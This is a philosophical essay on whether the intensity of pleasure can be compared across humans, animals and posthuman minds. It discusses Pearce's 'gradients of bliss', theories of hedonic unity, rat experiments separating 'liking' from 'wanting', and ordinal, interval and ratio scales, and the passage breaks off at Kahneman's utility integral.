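# Comparing the intensity of pleasure across different kinds of minds

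## What does it mean to compare a supernova with a glow-worm?

To compare pleasure between minds is to claim that one creature enjoys something more or less than another does. People often make such claims, as when a woman says that her dog loves the beach more than she does, or parents decide that a day at the fair will mean more to their six-year-old than to their teenager. Philosophers have wanted more exact comparisons because some theories of ethics tell people to add up happiness, which requires a measure. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness), listed intensity and duration first among the ways pleasures differ in amount. Those two are still the main measures. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) defends a theory on which enjoyable experiences make up a person's happiness,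 and each contributes just to the extent that it is more intense or lasts longer.

A clock can roughly measure how long a pleasure lasts, but its intensity is harder to measure. Some writers hold that animal, enhanced or artificial minds could feel pleasure many orders of magnitude more or less strongly than humans do. One image for this is a supernova next to a glow-worm. Both give off light, but the difference is so large that comparing them seems almost silly. Whether the comparison applies to pleasure depends on how much pleasure resembles light.

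### Some vocabulary

The *valence* of an experience is its pleasantness or unpleasantness. Getting into a warm bath has positive valence, and biting one's tongue has negative valence. Many experiences have both, such as hearing a song that reminds one of an old love affair, and it isn't obvious whether such a state has a single, slightly positive valence or two valences at once.

*Hedonic intensity* is how strongly pleasant or unpleasant an experience is at a given moment. The same glass of water is more pleasant after a long walk in the heat than at a desk. Intensity is separate from duration. A stubbed toe hurts a lot for half a minute, while a tight collar hurts a little all day. To judge which is worse overall, we would have to multiply intensity by duration, or do something similar.

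*Hedonic zero* is the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Reading a bus timetable is probably close to it. Hedonic zero differs from what psychologists call a person's hedonic set-point, the level around which their mood fluctuates and to which it tends to return after good or bad news. The set-point may be above hedonic zero in a cheerful person and below it in a depressed one. Dreamless sleep isn't at hedonic zero either, because a sleeper who feels nothing has no experience that could be neutral.

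A mind's *hedonic range* is the span from the worst to the best momentary feeling it can have. For a human being, the range might run from the pain of a kidney stone to the joy of the first weeks of being in love. Someone who has never had a kidney stone still has that pain in her range, because she is capable of feeling it. Most people have presumably never felt the extremes of their own range, so they are poor judges of how wide it is. A mind's *resolution* is the number of distinct levels of feeling it can tell apart within its range. Range and resolution can vary independently. A creature that could distinguish only "awful", "all right" and "wonderful" might still have a wider range than a wine critic who can distinguish three hundred shades of enjoyment.

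### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce (1995) used ideas like these in his online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Pearce is a British transhumanist, meaning that he wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life, and he argues that they should.

One difficulty is that suffering is useful. Pain keeps people from touching hot stoves, and worry leads them to see a doctor. Pearce answers that feelings guide action through *hedonic gradients*, which are differences in pleasantness between states. These differences can do so wherever the states lie on the scale. If that is right, a creature could live wholly above hedonic zero and still be guided by what he calls "heritable gradients of bliss".

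Suppose, for illustration, that a person's feelings run from −10 to +10, with hedonic zero in the middle. Keeping her hand on a hot stove gives −8 and taking it away gives 0, so she takes it away. If we add 50 to everything, her range runs from +40 to +60, and her worst moment is far better than her best moment used to be. She still takes her hand away, because that now gives +50 and keeping it there gives +42. In general, if option A feels better than option B, so that v(A) > v(B), then v(A) + c > v(B) + c for any constant c, and somebody who always picks the better-feeling option will make the same choice after the shift as before.

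Pearce sketches how this could be wired. The nerves that signal injury now connect to cells that produce pain. Engineers could re-route these nerves to neurons that produce slightly less pleasure than their neighbours, and an infant could then learn to protect itself by seeking whatever feels best.

The shift does alter choices between having an experience and having none, because these depend on whether the experience is above or below zero. Choices between two experiences are unaffected, since they depend only on the difference between them. A patient at −6 has a reason to accept an anaesthetic, because feeling nothing is better than feeling awful, but at +44 she no longer has that reason. A population that lived wholly above zero would presumably be keener than we are to stay awake and alive. This would not trouble Pearce, who says that exuberantly happy people have a fierce will to survive.

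David Pearce wants artificial bliss to vary in response to information, whereas most people who hear about artificial bliss picture a laboratory rat with an electrode in its reward pathways, pressing a lever for days and ignoring food and sleep. (Pearce takes the rat to be enjoying itself, which lever-pressing alone does not prove.) He accepts that a person could live at a constant maximum, but he doubts that a whole society would. He argues that a permanent maximum loses the information that pleasure and pain carry, and that creatures with no inclination to raise children will lose out to creatures that have one. He adds that chronic depression has the same defect, because any uniform state, good or bad, gives a creature no motivation to do or learn anything. The *David Pearce* page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarizes his proposal as "information-sensitive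 gradients of intelligent bliss". In posts collected on his website, HedWeb, he still wants gradients of bliss, or smart neural implants, to replace pain.

Some critics say that nobody can be happy without misery for comparison. Pearce answers that some people endure depression or pain for their whole lives, and that it would be cruel to tell them they aren't really suffering because they have no joyful memories for contrast. If misery needs no contrast, it is hard to see why joy should. This seems right, at least as a reply to the claim that everlasting happiness is incoherent.

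A more serious worry is that the unpleasantness of pain may serve a function that a mere dip in pleasure can't. Pearce points to robots, which learn to avoid damage and presumably feel nothing. Their example doesn't show that a nervous system descended from ours could do the same, and Pearce concedes that unpleasantness might prove indispensable for certain acts of judgement or self-examination. The human cases are not wholly reassuring either, since he grants in *Superhappiness*, a later essay from his research organisation, BLTC, that people lose their critical judgement during mania.

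The arithmetic also depends on an eight-point difference being as easy to notice at +50 as at zero. A candle is obvious in a dark room but nearly invisible in full sun, and if feelings work the same way, the woman at +50 may barely notice the stove. Pearce says in the BLTC essay that fine gradations of feeling can "presumably" serve well enough for most purposes, but no creature has been observed living that way, so nobody can say more than that.

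In the same essay, Pearce writes that people could conserve the ratios between their feelings while recalibrating the scale. Taken strictly, recalibration can't both keep those ratios and remove the suffering from a life with bad moments in it. Suppose a life contains two pleasures, at +2 and +4, and a toothache at −3. Adding 50 to each raises the toothache to +47, but the pleasures become +52 and +54, and the ratio between them drops from 2 to about 1.04. Multiplying by 50 keeps the ratio, at +100 and +200, but the toothache becomes −150. Pearce probably uses "ratio" loosely, to mean something like contrast. The gradients argument depends only on some feelings being better than others, not on how many times better they are.

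### Forty powers of ten

Fifty points of extra pleasure would be plenty for the woman at the stove. She wouldn't even need numbers, as long as all her feelings were pleasant and she could tell better from worse. But Pearce also makes a much bigger claim, one on the scale of the supernova comparison. In the BLTC essay, he tentatively predicts that posthumans, the redesigned descendants of humans, will live by gradients of bliss "literally billions of times richer" than anything biology allows today.

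Taken literally, the image compares the total power that two sources give off as light. A bright supernova near its peak emits roughly 10³⁶ watts and a glow-worm roughly 10⁻⁴ watts, so the supernova is about 10⁴⁰ times as bright. Either figure could be off by a factor of ten without spoiling the comparison. Pearce's "billions" come to 10⁹ or 10¹⁰, some thirty powers of ten smaller than the ratio in the image.

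A number like 10⁴⁰ can meaningfully compare the light of a supernova with that of a glow-worm, partly because light has a true zero. A source that gives off no light has zero power, and that zero isn't an arbitrary convention. Ten identical lamps also give off ten times the power of one, so anyone with ten lamps can check what "ten times" means. And the same kind of instrument can measure any source, in a hedge or in another galaxy.

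The instrument's reading has to be corrected for distance, because light weakens with the square of the distance it travels. A glow-worm one metre away and a supernova 10²⁰ metres away (roughly ten thousand light years) would look about equally bright to the naked eye if no dust got in between, because the extra distance dims the supernova's light by a factor of 10⁴⁰. An astronomer who knows both distances can calculate the real power of each.

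How much brighter a supernova is than a glow-worm depends on whether brightness means the total light or how strongly each bit of the surface shines. The supernova gives off more light in total mainly because it is enormous. A patch of it the size of a glow-worm's lantern would still outshine the lantern, but by far fewer powers of ten. Comparisons of pleasure have a similar ambiguity.

### What would have to be true of pleasure

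To say in earnest that one mind's pleasure stands to another's as a supernova does to a glow-worm, one has to make four assumptions:

1. Pleasure is one quantity.
2. It has a true zero and equal units.
3. The unit is the same for every mind.
4. The human maximum is far from the highest possible.

The green light of a glow-worm and the white light of a supernova can both be measured in watts. Similarly, a good joke feels nothing like a back rub, but the pleasure of each might still be an amount of the same thing. Someone still has to show that such a common quantity exists. Bentham thought that the children's game of push-pin was as good as poetry if it gave the same amount of pleasure. His successor, John Stuart Mill, held that intellectual pleasures are better in kind, whatever their amount. Pearce is nearer to Bentham. He thinks that people who chase very different things are all after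 the same core state, though they describe it differently, and he locates that state in the mesolimbic dopamine system, the brain's reward circuitry. Yet he also says that it is always worth distinguishing blissful satiety from the euphoria of wanting and pursuing. The pleasure of cooking dinner and the pleasure of a nap afterwards, for example, may not be amounts of one thing.

In the BLTC essay, Pearce calls the existence of a single pleasure-pain scale controversial, but argues that the question matters little because engineers could find several brain correlates of well-being and amplify them all. That may be true for engineering, but it doesn't help with comparisons. If someone's contentment increases a thousandfold and her eagerness tenfold, we can't say how many times happier she is without a way to weigh one against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions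 the view that there is no such thing as pleasure or pain at all, which would rule out such comparisons entirely. It cites Daniel Dennett for this view and Flanagan for a critique.

A pleasure scale would also need a zero and units, a difficulty Pearce himself raises in the BLTC essay. He says it makes sense to speak of becoming a thousand times taller, even if the biomechanics would be awkward, but asks whether it makes sense to speak of becoming a thousand times happier, "except as a rhetorical device". Height is measured in centimetres and, like a lamp's brightness, cannot fall below zero, but suffering lies below hedonic zero. Hedonic zero may be a real boundary in nature, or it may be a convenient mark like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale, where 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

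Pearce argues that happiness is quantifiable in principle. He assumes that conscious states either are brain states or always accompany them. Brain states involve particular kinds of molecules in particular arrangements. On his view, adding the right molecules would increase the number and size of the right brain states, and the amount of happiness in the world would rise accordingly.

The weak point is "accordingly". Converting a number of molecules into a number for happiness requires a rule, and that rule could be almost anything. The feeling might level off after the first doubling, for instance. Pearce's own example in the BLTC essay illustrates the problem. He reports that experimental gene therapy can multiply a thousandfold the opioid receptors on the nerve cells that carry pain signals between an arthritic joint and the spinal cord. The pain then goes away, but nobody would conclude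 that the joint now feels a thousand times better, or know how to check. An increase in "the number and size of the relevant states" is also ambiguous. It might mean that more brain tissue is feeling the same mild pleasure, which may be like adding more glow-worms, or that one experience has become more intense. Only the second is an increase in hedonic intensity.

Even if one man's pleasures come in equal steps from a true zero, and his neighbour's do too, his steps may not be the same size as hers. Both may give a bar of chocolate seven out of ten, yet either could be enjoying it much more than the other. Pearce falls back on the assumption that a person's core mental attributes are representative of their species. He admits that the principle behind this, the uniformity of nature, is unverifiable, but says that nobody can think without it. This assumption is reasonable for the neighbour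 and less so for a hen, and it gives hardly any support for comparisons with a posthuman engineered to feel differently from us.

Comparing intensities can be difficult even within one mind. Pearce remarks that memory depends heavily on one's current state, so once a pain has gone, we can't recall much of how dreadful it was. A person comparing today's headache with one she had in March is therefore relying on an unreliable memory. To compare different creatures, we can look at their behaviour, such as a child's shriek on a rollercoaster and the small smile of her grandfather beside her. Astronomers can correct a star's apparent brightness for its distance, but nobody yet knows what to correct for when inferring the intensity of a pleasure from behaviour.

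Pearce's prediction suggests a version of the image in which human beings are the glow-worm. But a perfect measure of pleasure might show that the best moments of a human life are already near the top of what any nervous system can produce. Pearce thinks otherwise because natural selection shaped our feelings to spread genes, not to maximize happiness, and gave us feedback mechanisms that pull mood back down after every success. This makes it plausible that pleasures more intense than ours are possible, but doesn't show how much more intense they could be. He allows that today's brain cannot sustain the intensities of a drug like crack cocaine without substantial redesign, and that it is unclear how many orders of magnitude larger a brain could become before it reached its own limits.

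The four assumptions can fail separately, and some claims need fewer of them than others. Pearce suggests in the BLTC essay that the lowest feelings of posthumans could lie above the highest feelings of people today. This requires that feelings in different minds can be ranked as better or worse, and that feelings better than the human maximum are possible, but it doesn't require units. The claim "billions of times richer" requires all four assumptions.

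The question matters to anyone who weighs one creature's happiness against another's, and most people do. A charity with a fixed budget chooses between helping hens and helping dogs. A government that bans a type of cage, and so raises the price of eggs, trades some of shoppers' comfort for that of hens. If intensities are comparable and differ by large factors, those factors outweigh everything else in these decisions. The lower end of Pearce's prediction, for example, is a factor of one billion. If that factor applies to the best feeling a human can have, and pleasure is measured as intensity times duration, then one minute of posthuman bliss equals a billion minutes of that feeling, or about 1,900 years.

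The same reasoning applies to simpler minds. In the BLTC essay, Pearce asks readers to assume that some human experiences are more valuable than an earthworm's best, and to consider whether posthuman experiences might be proportionately more valuable than ours. He is comparing value, which may not track intensity. But if it does, and a worm's pleasures are a billionth as intense as ours, a gardener can dig without worrying about the worms, and a posthuman could say the same about building on top of us. If there is no common unit, neither calculation is right or wrong, and the charity with the fixed budget will have to choose on some other basis.

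## What makes one pleasure more intense than another?

One pleasure can be more intense than another only if they share something that one has more of. Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, asks whether the taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story have any such thing in common. He points out that people rank pleasures fairly easily. Most would say that bread is nicer than flour but not as nice as cookies. The same activity can also go from pleasant to unpleasant. Someone might enjoy four slices of bread, feel indifferent to the next two, and suffer if he keeps eating.

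Many philosophers think different pleasures are harder to compare than they seem. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and could find no distinctive quality that they all share. Fred Feldman contrasted the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, bracing pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Pains vary too, since grief doesn't feel like a bee sting. Philosophers call this argument the heterogeneity objection. If it succeeds, a joke and a back rub may have no quality in common that could make one more pleasant than the other.

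People who think all pleasures share a common quantity have looked for it in a feeling, in an attitude towards the experience, and in what the experience represents or commands. "More intense" means something different in each theory. An example can help show which theories would allow comparisons between minds. An octopus is eating a crab and a woman is eating a crab sandwich, and we assume that the octopus is conscious and enjoys its meal.

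### A feeling that all pleasures share

The simplest theory is that all pleasures feel alike in some respect, and that a more intense pleasure has more of that feeling. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, holds this view. He separately claims that every pleasure has a size, which depends only on its intensity and duration and could in principle be measured numerically. He needs this second claim because experiences could share a feeling that doesn't come in measurable amounts.

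Moen reads Bentham as saying that a pleasant experience causes a second experience, which is the pleasure. Moen compares this to having a "hedonometer" in the head. Sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes have little in common, but they all move the mercury in a thermometer. In the same way, music and crab sandwiches could both move the needle of the hedonometer. If minds worked like this, pleasure would clearly be one quantity.

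Moen doubts that human minds register pleasure and pain on a single scale. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stuart Rachels, who noticed that jamming a finger produces pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in mood. William Alston argued similarly that if pleasure were a separate experience, very intense pleasure would draw attention away from its cause, but people enjoying sex tend to attend to the sex. Moen also suggests eating a chocolate bar while pinching a finger. If both sensations are mild, one can feel the pleasure and the pain at the same time, which a single reading on that scale couldn't represent.

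His own theory, *dimensionalism*, treats pleasantness as a dimension along which experiences vary, with unpleasantness below zero. He borrows an analogy from Shelly Kagan, who compares pleasantness to the loudness of a sound. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound very different, but each has a volume, which isn't an extra sound heard alongside it. Likewise, pleasures could differ as much as Parfit and Feldman say and still be more or less pleasant than one another.

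This is a good answer to anyone who thinks variety alone rules out a common quantity, but it doesn't prove that there is one. We also call tasks more or less difficult, and most people would agree that climbing Everest is harder than solving a children's crossword. Yet difficulty may be a bundle of several things, such as the strength, vocabulary and nerve a task demands, and there may be no fact about whether solving a very hard crossword is harder than climbing a moderate hill. Moen argues that pleasures must be commensurable because any dimension allows for more and less. That's true of a dimension, but pleasantness might be a bundle, like difficulty.

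If Moen is right, the octopus and the woman could both have the quantity. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels argues that experiences are pleasant intrinsically, meaning their pleasantness doesn't depend on anyone's motives or attitudes. An exact copy of the woman's experience would then be equally pleasant in any creature. There could be a fact about whether the octopus or the woman was enjoying the crab more, even if nobody could discover it.

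Moen offers a speculative reason to think that different species do share this dimension. He argues that consciousness could only have helped animals survive if experiences drew them towards some things and away from others, so valence must be as old as consciousness. But the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, simple, worm-like animal. If it wasn't conscious, consciousness arose separately in the two lineages, and Moen's argument would imply only that each has some kind of valence, not that both have the same kind.

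### An attitude towards the experience

Other philosophers say that the only thing pleasures have in common is that we like or want them. Chris Heathwood, whom Moen discusses, says that a sensation is a sensory pleasure if the person having it wants that very sensation, for its own sake, at the moment she has it. The natural extension to intensity is that the more strongly she wants the sensation, the more intense the pleasure. The variety of pleasures is not a problem for this theory, because people can want both a massage and a well-written philosophy paper. Coffee also seems to taste much the same to a child and an adult, though usually only the adult enjoys it, and the theory explains this by saying that the adult has come to want that taste.

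Heathwood defines a pleasant sensation as one that we want while we are having it. Moen thinks this gets the explanation backwards, because we want pancakes for their pleasant taste. If a pleasant taste were just a taste that we want, "I want pancakes because they're pleasant" would mean "I want pancakes because I want them". Heathwood could reply that a man orders pancakes because he expects to want their taste while he is eating them, which does explain his order. Moen also observes that people can get something they have long wanted and find no pleasure in it. That seems right, but Heathwood's definition doesn't count earlier desires, and someone disappointed by an expensive wine presumably doesn't want its taste as she swallows it. Pleasant surprises are harder for Heathwood to explain, since they can, according to Moen, please us before we have had time to form any desire.

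Desire is also a problematic measure of intensity because the strength of a desire may not be a single quantity either. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* distinguishes accounts that measure a desire by how it feels, by how much the person values its object, and by how strongly it moves her to act. It then adds how long the desire lasts and how often it recurs. Suppose a man has a violent craving for a cigarette that passes in a minute, and a mild but steady wish to see his daughter that would take him across the country. Either desire could count as the stronger one, depending on the measure used.

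Choosing one of these measures doesn't help much. If the strength of a desire is the intensity of the feeling that goes with it, we return to the theory that intensity is a feeling. If it's the desire's power to move someone to act, both the octopus's desire and the woman's could have it, since each will go to some trouble for crab. But how much trouble they take also depends on how hungry they are and what else they want, and choices are doubtful evidence for comparing one mind with another.

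### A representation or a command

Some philosophers explain feelings by their content, meaning what they represent or command. *Mental strength* (Morales, 2023) describes this approach to pain. On a view Morales takes from Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, the pain of a stubbed toe represents a disturbance in the toe, including its extent and intensity. Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein hold instead that a pain's content is a command. We can apply the same ideas to pleasure. The pleasure of tasting crab would represent the crab as good, or it would be the command "more of this". The pleasure's intensity would be the amount of goodness represented, or the force of the command.

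Morales argues against the view that the intensity of a pain is just the intensity of the damage it represents. He relies on experiments in which researchers kept a painful stimulus constant while distracting the subject, who then usually reported less pain. Suppose the damage to a toe is 5 units, and a distracted person feels 3. If distraction merely made the representation less accurate, she should sometimes feel 7. Morales thinks it would be bizarre for the error always to be an underestimate.

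It may be less bizarre than Morales suggests, because estimates based on poor information often lean towards a default. Someone who glances at a crowd through a gap in a fence will probably underestimate its size, because he counts only the people he can see. A brain that assumed no damage by default would also underestimate damage when it had little evidence. Morales doesn't extend his objection to commands.

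Comparisons between minds are harder on these theories. Two brains might each represent crab as "very good" without representing it as equally good, just as a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer can both read 30 at very different temperatures. To compare the octopus with the woman, we would need a way to convert one scale into the other. The same problem arises if a command's force consists in which other commands it overrides. The octopus might stop whatever else it was doing to get a crab, and the woman might do the same for her sandwich, but this would show only that each command ranked first in its own mind.

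It's also easy to represent a very large amount, just as writing 10⁴⁰ is almost as easy as writing 10. If a mind could represent its meal as 10⁴⁰ times better than ours, it wouldn't follow that the meal felt any better, unless the theory also explained how representing a larger number makes a feeling more intense.

### Strong experiences that are not strong pleasures

An experience can be strong in several ways that have little to do with how pleasant it is, and one of these is sensory strength. The tenth spoonful of honey may taste as sweet as the first, but by then most people would rather stop. The sensory intensity of pain can also vary separately from its unpleasantness. Morales reports that people with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, describe the sensory intensity of a pinprick much as anyone else would, but don't find it unpleasant and feel no need to avoid it. When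 researchers electrically stimulated the nerves of dental patients who had been given the painkiller fentanyl, the patients said the pain was less intense than without the drug, but just as unpleasant.

Arousal is also different from pleasure. A person dozing in a warm bath may be very comfortable and barely awake. Pearce mentions dysphoric mania, an unpleasant high in which people are very excited but also angry, panicky or paranoid. Vividness is separate from pleasure too. One can picture a bus timetable in detail without enjoying it, or take great pleasure in a blurred memory of a first kiss.

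Morales thinks that something real unites many of these kinds of strength. He calls it *mental strength*, which is how much of someone's stream of consciousness an experience takes up. Sensory strength, unpleasantness and worry about what the pain means can all add to the mental strength of a pain. Brightness, detail and stability can add to that of a mental image. None of these features alone determines mental strength, since some people can vividly imagine a dim candle.

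Morales's main argument for a single quantity is that experiences of different kinds crowd one another out. When you stub your toe on the way to the shower, you stop worrying about being late for work, and someone lost in a daydream may not notice the room around her. He thinks this would be hard to explain if the strength of a pain and the strength of a worry were unrelated. He predicts that people who can't form mental images will get less pain relief from trying to imagine something than people with vivid imaginations do, even if both groups try equally hard.

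Even if he's right, mental strength can't be hedonic intensity, because the sound of a fire alarm has plenty of mental strength and gives nobody any pleasure. At most, mental strength would be one ingredient in a pleasure. It's also unclear how to compare it between minds. Morales writes that simultaneous experiences seem to divide a limited total of mental strength. If so, we may notice only an experience's share of our own total. The crab might take up all of the octopus's total while the sandwich took up half of the woman's, but her experience would still be stronger if her total were more than twice as large. We'd need to know both totals to compare the two experiences.

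Morales doubts that anybody can meaningfully call a toothache twice as strong as a headache. He compares the strength of an experience to temperature, and says it makes no sense to call a cup of tea twice as hot as a glass of cold water. The comparison is less discouraging than he intends, because temperature has an absolute zero, and physicists who measure from it can say that one gas is twice as hot as another. This doesn't settle whether feelings have a similar zero point.

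### "Liking" and "wanting"

Pleasure is especially easy to confuse with motivation, because we usually pursue what we enjoy. In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Researchers began to move away from this theory only in the 2000s. Robinson and Berridge write in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that they believed it too, until Berridge's experiments on rats changed their minds.

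Berridge distinguishes "liking", the brain's immediate pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on behaviour. He explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that the quotation marks indicate processes that scientists can detect from the outside and that may or may not come with conscious feelings.

To study "liking" separately, researchers need a measure that doesn't require the animal to go and get anything. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) describes the one Berridge's laboratory uses, the taste reactivity test. An experimenter runs a solution through a thin tube into a rat's mouth and counts the rat's reactions. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, for example, the experimenters delivered one millilitre of sugar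 water over a minute and filmed the rats from below using a mirror. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws. Bitter quinine makes them gape, rub their chins and wash their faces. Human infants make similar faces in response to these tastes.

These reactions seem to track pleasantness rather than sweetness. Hungry rats react more positively to sugar than full ones do. Rats normally gape at very salty water, but they lick their lips at it when they are short of salt. They also gape at a sweet taste that has previously come with nausea. The reactions also come in degrees. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports that more concentrated sugar produced more tongue protrusions.

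With this measure in hand, researchers could change one part of the brain at a time and see whether "liking" and "wanting" moved together. Several results suggest that they need not:

- Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that they were studying. As Robinson and Berridge report, the rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but they reacted to sugar in their mouths with normal "liking".
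- Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran an electric current into the lateral hypothalamus, a region long associated with hunger. Castro and colleagues report that the rats ate over four times as much. Their "liking" reactions to sugar didn't increase, and if anything they showed more disgust.
- Rats short of salt normally seek out salty water. After damage to the central amygdala, they no longer sought it, or swallowed more of it when an experimenter put it in their mouths. Their faces still changed from disgust to "liking".
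- Drugs that act like opium on small "hedonic hotspots" do increase "liking". At the most responsive sites in the nucleus accumbens, the number of positive reactions to sugar rose by at least 250 per cent.

The human evidence fits this pattern. Robinson and Berridge report that people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they're too apathetic to pursue such things. Robinson and Berridge also describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more.

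Some evidence goes against a clean split between "wanting" and "liking". When a rat drinks freely, it licks in bursts, which are shorter when the sugar is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that some dopamine-blocking drugs shorten the bursts in the same way, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. Castro and colleagues respond that licking from a spout is voluntary, so it depends on "wanting" as well as "liking". Their response is reasonable, but it assumes that the facial reactions are the better measure of pleasure.

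Facial expressions aren't a perfect measure of pleasure either. After researchers disconnect a rat's forebrain from its brainstem, the rat can still make these expressions, although hunger no longer affects them. And since "liking" may be unconscious, we can't tell from the number of tongue protrusions how much pleasure the rat feels, if it feels any.

### The rat at the lever

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Pearce thinks such a rat is enjoying itself. He calls it a "little bundle of joy" and adds that it prefers the current even to sex. His interpretation was natural when most neuroscientists equated dopamine with pleasure, and some still wrote that way after Pearce published his manifesto.

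The lever-pressing directly shows strong "wanting". To infer strong pleasure from it, we have to assume that animals work hardest for what they enjoy most, which is often a fair assumption. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* takes the cautious view that wanting normally follows the value of a reward, and that the two usually diverge when something interferes with the brain's dopamine systems. An electrode in the reward pathways interferes with those systems, so this is one of the cases where we should trust the assumption least.

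Before anyone had tested the idea, Bartley Hoebel suggested that current in the lateral hypothalamus might be rewarding partly because it made food taste better. Berridge and Valenstein's experiment counts against that suggestion, but it doesn't prove that the current gives no pleasure. They measured the rat's reaction to sugar, and the current might be pleasant in some way that never shows on a rat's face. We can't tell from the number of presses whether the animal is in bliss or is like someone scratching a mosquito bite, unable to stop and not enjoying it much.

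If a pleasure's intensity were simply its power to make a creature seek more, or the force of the command "more of this", the rats that ate four times as much would have been enjoying their food far more, regardless of their facial expressions. Supporters of either theory can reply that they mean something other than this kind of motivation. Heathwood, for example, could say that he means wanting the taste itself, not wanting to go on eating. They would then have to explain how to measure intensity without relying on how hard the animal works.

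Pearce's larger proposal doesn't depend on the rat. He also writes that extra dopamine strengthens motivation and widens the range of activities that seem worth pursuing, which fits the newer research well. But amplifying only the dopamine system might make people extremely eager but no happier. The opioid hotspots look like a better target. Castro and colleagues describe one of about 0.8 cubic millimetres in the rear half of the ventral pallidum. When researchers damage or silence that area, rats gape at sugar as though it were bitter.

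The experiments on these hotspots tested reactions to tastes, mostly sugar. They can't show whether the pleasure of a joke, or of knowing that one's child is happy, depends on the same few cubic millimetres of brain, so they don't establish that the hotspots are the hedonometer Moen couldn't find by introspection.

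## Can one mind's pleasures be put on a numerical scale?

Even if pleasantness is a single quantity, a person's ratings may only rank her experiences. A patient who rates his pain 6 out of 10 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday may mean only that Tuesday was better, not that the pain halved, in which case he could just as well have said 6 and 5. We need to know whether one of a person's pleasures can be even twice as intense as another before asking whether one creature's pleasure could be a thousand times as intense as another creature's.

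### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

We can sort scales by how freely we could change their numbers without losing any information.

On an *ordinal scale*, the numbers show only the order. If we relabelled places 1, 2 and 3 in a race as 10, 11 and 500, we would still know who beat whom. In the same way, we can replace every number x on the scale with f(x), provided that a larger x always gives a larger f(x).

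An *interval scale* also lets us compare differences. Its numbers can be changed only from x to ax + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, and the two rises are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

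On a *ratio scale*, zero means none of the quantity and only the unit is arbitrary, so the only change allowed is multiplying every value by the same positive number. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

A claim is about the thing measured, and not just about our choice of numbers, only if it stays true under every change that the scale allows. Measurement theorists call such claims *meaningful* and other numerical claims *meaningless*, though a claim that is meaningless in this technical sense can still be good English.

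Suppose Ruth rates each hour of her evenings from 1 to 10. On Monday she spends two hours at a concert and gives each a 5. On Tuesday she gives an hour at a party an 8 and an hour of washing-up a 1. If we add up her ratings, Monday wins by 10 to 9. But suppose each extra point stands for a doubling, so that the intensity is 2 to the power of the rating. People's ratings may be closer to logarithmic than to linear. Monday then comes to 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 64 and Tuesday to 2⁸ + 2¹ = 258, so Tuesday was about four times as good. Ruth's ranking of the individual hours is the same in both cases. If her ratings are only ordinal, we can't find out which evening was better by adding them up.

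Now suppose her points do stand for equal steps, but nobody has asked her where the neutral point is. She can spend two hours gardening, which she rates 3, or one hour swimming, which she rates 5. Gardening seems to give more pleasure in total, by 6 to 5. But if she gives a 2 to hours that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, the true intensities are 1 and 3, and swimming gives more, by 3 to 2.

The choice of zero didn't matter when we compared two evenings of equal length. If we change every rating from x to ax + b, where a is positive, the total for an episode lasting T hours changes from S to aS + bT. Two episodes of equal length have the same bT added, so their order stays the same. If their lengths differ, the added amounts differ too, and the order can reverse. So an interval scale is enough for comparing episodes of the same length, but comparing episodes of different lengths requires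 a ratio scale.

A measurement of pleasure would not have to be precise to be on a ratio scale. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilo still measures weight on one. Knutsson, who doubts that anyone can sum happiness, agrees that the measurement could be approximate but says it would have to be on the right kind of scale. He doesn't believe that pleasure and suffering have enough structure for that.

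### Time as a ruler

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve on a moving sheet. The amount of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) worked out in *Back to Bentham?* when that area would be the right measure.

They start with *instant utility*, which is how good or bad an experience is at a given moment, and they suppose that somebody can rank whole episodes as better or worse overall. They then require the ranking to meet these conditions:

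- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode makes it neither better nor worse.
- Improving the feeling at any moment never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing part of an episode with something better overall makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before and after.

They also assume that the ranking covers every pair of episodes, is transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and doesn't jump when feelings change very slightly. They prove that a ranking meets all these requirements exactly when some function v turns instant utilities into values, with v(0) = 0, so that the better episode is always the one with the larger total

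V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t.

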